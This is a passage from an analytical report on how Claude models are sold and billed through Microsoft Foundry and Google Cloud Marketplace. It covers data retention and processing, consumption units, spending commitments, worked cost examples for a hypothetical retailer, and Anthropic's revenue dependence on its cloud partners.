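Zero data retention is available in Foundry, and Anthropic's 30-day rule for the Fable and Mythos models doesn't affect the seven models on Azure. A company that moves from Opus 5.5 on Azure to Fable 5.2 normally comes under that rule and also loses the option of US-only inference.

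### Claude Consumption Units

Microsoft bills for Claude in Claude Consumption Units (CCUs), the same unit Amazon uses on its invoices for Claude Platform on AWS. One CCU always costs one cent. Anthropic prices the customer's usage in dollars at its standard rates, subtracts any negotiated discount and converts the result to CCUs. It reports the total to Microsoft's marketplace every hour, and Microsoft bills the customer monthly.

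Suppose the retailer's website sends 500,000 questions to Haiku 5.5 in a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. Its analysts use Opus 5.5.

| Use | Input | Output | Price | CCUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, Haiku 5.5 | 1 billion tokens at $0.10 per million | 200 million tokens at $0.50 per million | $200 | 20,000 |
| Analysts, Opus 5.5 | 100 million tokens at $4 per million | 20 million tokens at $20 per million | $800 | 80,000 |
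| Total | | | $1,000 | 100,000 |

The Azure invoice has a single line for 100,000 CCUs. It doesn't show that the analysts account for four-fifths of the cost, so the retailer has to look in Foundry for the breakdown by model. With a 10 percent discount, the invoice would show 90,000 CCUs, still at one cent each. Limiting all inference to the United States would raise the undiscounted total to 110,000 CCUs.

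There is no minimum purchase, and for eligible customers the spending counts towards an Azure commitment. In May, however, Microsoft excluded subscriptions funded only by Azure credits, and warned that it would charge any credit card on file instead of using the credits. A start-up that plans to pay for Claude with free Azure credits should check whether this rule still applies before it sends many requests.

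### Whether Microsoft runs Claude itself

Microsoft runs some other companies' models, most notably OpenAI's, but there is no sign that it runs Claude for customers. Its June documentation classed Claude in Foundry as a "Non-Microsoft Product".

The closest case is Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which works inside programs such as Word and Excel and lets users choose Claude for some tasks. Since January 2026 Anthropic has been Microsoft's subprocessor there, so Microsoft's contract with the customer applies. In Foundry, Anthropic is an independent processor with its own terms. Microsoft also distinguishes subprocessors from the models it hosts and operates itself, which suggests that Anthropic still runs Claude in Copilot.

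Microsoft's contract doesn't cover every Claude model in Copilot. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) explains that models such as Fable 5 have a separate setting, which is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, Anthropic stores the data for those models outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft.

Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, promised that by the end of 2026 Microsoft would process Copilot customers' Claude requests within the European Union and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. A German company could then use Claude in Word with that assurance, but not in a program it built on Claude in Foundry. The commitment doesn't require Microsoft to run the model itself, so Foundry may also be able to offer European processing without a change of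 operator.

### Operator and host

Foundry customers can change whose machines Claude runs on without changing who operates it. "Anthropic-managed" means that Anthropic operates the service, but doesn't specify whose machines it uses. For Google Cloud, the buyer has to rely on Anthropic's separate statement that inference runs there. At Amazon, the machines changed for newer workspaces in September, while the product's name and the data processor stayed the same.

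The difference matters when a company reviews a purchase, because the company needs to know more than who manages the service. Suppose one bank has approved Microsoft as a data processor but not Anthropic. Choosing Azure hosting doesn't help, because Anthropic would still process the prompts under its own terms. A second bank has approved Anthropic, but its security rules require all customer data to stay on Azure. It can use Opus 5.5 with Azure hosting, though it should check whether its rules also cover the billing and safety records that Anthropic keeps elsewhere.

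## What the arrangement is worth to each company

Customers pay Google for the Anthropic-managed offering, and Google keeps a fee and sends the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Google for the computers that run the model. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains if the sale makes Anthropic more valuable.

### From the Marketplace to the invoice

Once a customer has subscribed on Google Cloud Marketplace, the money moves in four steps:

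1. Anthropic counts the tokens that the customer's programs use, works out the price and presumably reports it to Google, as it does every hour to Microsoft's marketplace.
2. Google adds the charge to the customer's invoice, alongside storage, databases and everything else.
3. Google subtracts the same amount from whatever remains of the customer's spending commitment.
4. The customer pays Google, and Google passes on Anthropic's share.

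On the Google-managed offering, Google can count the tokens itself, but the other steps are the same.

Google Cloud lets customers count 100 percent of their Marketplace spending towards a commitment, with some exceptions. One exception is for services that don't run on Google Cloud, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to run inference there. If Claude ran on Amazon's machines instead, purchases would presumably not count, and customers with commitments would lose one of the main reasons to buy it. Companies that buy Google Cloud through a reseller can count their Marketplace purchases only if the seller, here Anthropic, has joined Google's resale programme.

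Google can change these exceptions at its sole discretion. A company that signs a larger commitment because it expects to spend a lot on Claude takes a small risk that Google will change them before the contract ends.

### A year of Claude at list price

More than 2,000 companies each used over 100 billion tokens on Google's cloud in a year, according to figures from Google's chief executive quoted in CIO Dive. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples now uses about that many tokens a year. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer shoppers on its website, and its analysts use Claude Opus 5. The table applies the global prices for the Google-managed offering as of August 2026, from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

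| Use | Tokens per month | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, input | 5 billion | $1.00 | $5,000 |
| Website, output | 1 billion | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Analysts, new input | 1 billion | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Analysts, input stored in the cache | 160 million | $6.25 | $1,000 |
| Analysts, input read from the cache | 2 billion | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Analysts, output | 400 million | $25.00 | $10,000 |
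| Total | 9.56 billion | | $27,000 |

Output is about 15 percent of the tokens but more than half of the bill. Caching saves the retailer $8,800 a month, because the cached tokens would have cost $10,800 as ordinary input. Google doesn't charge for requests that fail. If the retailer kept all its processing in the European Union, the 10 percent surcharge would raise the bill to $29,700.

The retailer spends $324,000 a year on Claude. If it has committed to spend $3.6 million with Google over three years, or $1.2 million a year, its Claude spending covers 27 percent of each year's commitment.

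How much that is worth depends on what else the retailer buys from Google. If it already spends $1.5 million a year on other Google services, it would meet the commitment without Claude. Buying Claude through Google then saves paperwork but no money, though it may help the retailer negotiate a better discount next time. If it spends only $900,000 on other services, it would normally have to pay Google the $300,000 shortfall. Buying Claude through Google covers that shortfall, so the retailer pays Google $1,224,000 in total. Buying the same Claude usage directly from Anthropic would bring its combined costs to $1,524,000.

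Falling prices can reopen the gap. The same tokens would cost about $14,600 a month at the rates Anthropic charged in November for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, assuming cached tokens kept the same price relative to ordinary input. The retailer would spend less on AI, but Claude would use up less than 15 percent of the commitment instead of 27 percent.

Google's general price for reserved capacity is about $2,700 a month per unit on a one-month term. If that price applies to Claude, the 35-unit minimum Google set for Opus 4.5 would cost about $94,500 a month, three and a half times the retailer's whole pay-per-use bill.

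### Whether both offerings cost the same

The two offerings probably have the same list prices. Anthropic's product page lists no price for the Anthropic-managed offering, but the service is the Claude API, and Anthropic charges its standard rates when it sells Claude through Microsoft. Both offerings also cost 10 percent more when the customer restricts where inference runs. Customers should still check the Marketplace price before signing, because Anthropic sets the price of its offering and Google publishes the price of the other.

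Discounts are harder to compare. Google's Flexible Savings Plans work differently from the large commitments companies negotiate with its sales staff. Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans* explains that a customer promises to spend a fixed amount on AI every month and gets 10 percent off for a one-year plan or 20 percent off for a three-year plan. The customer loses whatever it doesn't use in a month and can't cancel the plan. A one-year plan therefore saves money only if the customer uses more than 90 percent of the commitment on discounted products, and a three-year plan only if it uses more than 80 percent.

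In August, Google's price list included discounted plan prices for Gemini and several other companies' models, including Meta's and DeepSeek's, but not for Claude. Spending on some products counts against a plan without being discounted, and Claude on the Google-managed offering may be one of them. For the Anthropic-managed offering, Anthropic advertises only that purchases count towards a Google Cloud commitment, which is a different benefit. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's models are sold through the Marketplace and qualify for the plans, so being sold there doesn't rule out a plan discount. Google may have extended the plans to Claude since August, but a buyer can't count on 10 or 20 percent off either offering without seeing the exact model on Google's list of eligible products.

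A company's general discount on Google Cloud may not apply to Claude. Google Cloud's *Discount Exclusions* lists generative AI and Marketplace products as excluded from some discounts. A special price for one Claude offering is also unlikely to apply to the other, judging by Amazon's rule for its two services.

### What Anthropic earns and what it gives up

Anthropic depends on the cloud companies for almost half its sales. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft of the filing, reported that sales through Amazon and Google made up 11 percent of revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. The 2025 share was about $2.16 billion. In the first half of 2026 the share, now including Microsoft, was 48 percent, according to Hindustan Times. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026)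 reported total revenue of $16.3 billion for those six months, so sales through the three companies were about $7.8 billion.

The clouds' share of sales seems to have risen. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees for 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar. The true figure may be lower, because channel partners include other companies. But the clouds' share could have stayed at 16 cents only if more than half of the increase went to those other companies, which seems unlikely.

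These figures don't include what Google keeps from the Anthropic-managed offering, which launched almost four months after the period they cover. The terms could well be different, because Google does less for its fee when Anthropic runs the service. But Anthropic has to pay for the inference, so even a much lower fee wouldn't necessarily make the new offering more profitable for Anthropic than the old one.

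Anthropic records these sales before subtracting the clouds' share. Take the retailer's $27,000 monthly bill and a fee of 16 percent:

| | Anthropic's method (gross) | The alternative (net) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27,000 | $22,680 |
| Fee, recorded as a marketing cost | $4,320 | None |
| Left after the fee | $22,680 | $22,680 |

The profit is the same, but revenue looks larger under the gross method. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the company that provides the service, because it sets the price and delivers Claude to the customer. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that American accounting rules permit both methods in the right circumstances. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the Anthropic-managed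 offering than for the Google-managed one, where Google operates the service and processes the data. If customers move from the old offering to the new one, OpenAI's objection will be somewhat weaker, but it will still matter to anyone comparing the two companies' revenue.

In its filing, Anthropic says the cloud partnerships let it reach far more customers than it could alone, but that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. They also collect much of its money. At the end of 2025 they accounted for 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A dispute with one of them could delay Anthropic's receipt of money that customers had already paid.

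The Anthropic-managed offering reduces this dependence only in part, because Google still collects the money and supplies the computers.

### Google's several interests

Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg's calculations, put Google's stake at 6.6 percent or more. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At those values, Google's stake was worth roughly $100 billion to $130 billion. That is many times what Google could earn in fees on Claude in a year, so Google has a strong financial reason to help Anthropic sell more, even when customers choose the service Google doesn't run.

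Google's stake doesn't give it ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* names Google and Amazon among the holders. Google's influence comes more from its contracts with Anthropic than from its shares.

The largest of these are for computing power. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, an average of about $16 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. That yearly average is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire revenue in the first half of 2026. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) takes its headline from Anthropic's own description of the obligation. Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as the retailer with its $3.6 million commitment, but with far more money at stake. Every customer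 of the Anthropic-managed offering helps Anthropic use computers that it has to pay for anyway.

In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply Anthropic with several more gigawatts of its custom AI chips (TPUs), starting in 2027. Some of the capacity will come through Google's cloud and some through the chipmaker Broadcom. In the same announcement, Google said that "thousands" of customers use Claude through its cloud. Amazon Bedrock has more than 100,000 Claude customers. The two companies may count customers differently, but Google probably has more room to grow as a seller of Claude.

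Google also competes with Claude through Gemini, and can do so on price. In August it charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. A three-year savings plan cut the Gemini prices to $1.60 and $9.60. The model with the lower price per token isn't always cheaper for a given job, because it may need more tokens or more attempts. But a discount that covers Gemini and not Claude still encourages customers to try Gemini first.

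These interests conflict, but together they probably explain why Google agreed to sell a competitor to its own Claude service. Amazon had offered an Anthropic-run version since May. A customer who wanted one could have moved its Claude spending to Amazon. Google would then have lost its fee, and the customer would have had less reason to stay with Google. With the new offering, Google gives up control of the service but still collects the fee, bills the customer and receives rent from Anthropic for the computers.

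### OpenAI's models on the same invoice

Google sells OpenAI's models on similar financial terms. Customers buy through the Marketplace, pay on their Google invoice and can use existing commitments. On 21 October, the two companies announced a private preview of three models: GPT-6 Astra for the hardest work, GPT-6.1 Sol at a lower price and GPT-6 Luna for quick everyday tasks. Customers in the preview can also connect Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to Google's platform. OpenAI planned to open the models to all customers within weeks, and said that Microsoft remained its main cloud partner.

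Neither company explained who operates the service from day to day. Digital Matters reported that Google promised to run the models on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, behind isolated gateways, and to keep prompts inside the customer's data perimeter. Help Net Security added that Google Cloud processes requests from Codex. These details suggest that Google runs the models, but they also fit a service that OpenAI operates on Google's machines, much as Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's.

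The gap affects the same decisions as it does with Claude. A bank that has approved Google but not OpenAI can't tell from the announcement whether it may send customer data to GPT-6 Astra. At launch, it also couldn't find out which regions would process its requests, and it couldn't get zero data retention, which Google listed as coming soon.

### More models, one cloud

Google presents these deals as giving customers more choice. CNA reported that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has called it an open platform that welcomes any model popular with developers. Google also claims to be the only one of the largest cloud providers to offer Gemini, Claude and GPT together. That comparison favors Google because it decides who else may sell Gemini.

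A company already on Google Cloud can test three makers' models without a separate purchasing review for each, and it can now choose who runs Claude. It can also leave Google and keep using Claude, because Amazon and Microsoft sell it too and a simple program is easy to move.

Spending commitments limit this freedom. The retailer that is $300,000 short of its target pays only $24,000 more than it already owes when it buys $324,000 of Claude through Google. To match that, Amazon or Anthropic would have to sell it the same usage for $24,000, a discount of more than 90 percent that no seller could reasonably offer. Commitments also constrain the model makers. Because Marketplace services must run on Google Cloud, they have to rent Google's computers if they want a share of customers' committed spending.

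Savings plans can also tie a customer to particular models. Suppose a company takes a one-year plan at $18,000 a month, which covers Gemini usage with a list price of $20,000. Three months later it finds that Claude does half the work better and moves that half. If Claude doesn't count towards the plan, the company still pays $18,000 a month but uses only $10,000 worth of Gemini, and it pays for Claude separately.

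The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined parts of this problem in an investigation of the cloud market that it finished in July 2025, before either Google or Amazon sold an Anthropic-run service. It did not find that discounts for committed spending were harming competition. It was more worried about fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between clouds. It also found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. On that evidence, the retailer's databases are probably a stronger reason for it to stay with Google than its Claude contract is. But the investigation covered cloud services in general, and AI bills that grow several times over in a year could make spending commitments matter more than they did then.

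In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, including Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic. They were concerned that such deals could make it expensive for a developer to change clouds and give the cloud provider sensitive information about a competitor. Anthropic's filing supports both concerns. The company expects that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, and it warns that the cloud providers can see its commercial terms. It also acknowledges that these partnerships have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

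A customer has more control over its own commitment than over Anthropic's. The retailer could promise Google $900,000 a year, the amount it expects to spend without Claude, instead of $1.2 million. It would probably get a smaller discount, but it could move its Claude spending to Amazon or Anthropic without owing Google for the difference. If it kept buying Claude through Google, that spending would still help it meet the commitment in a year when it needed less of Google's other services.
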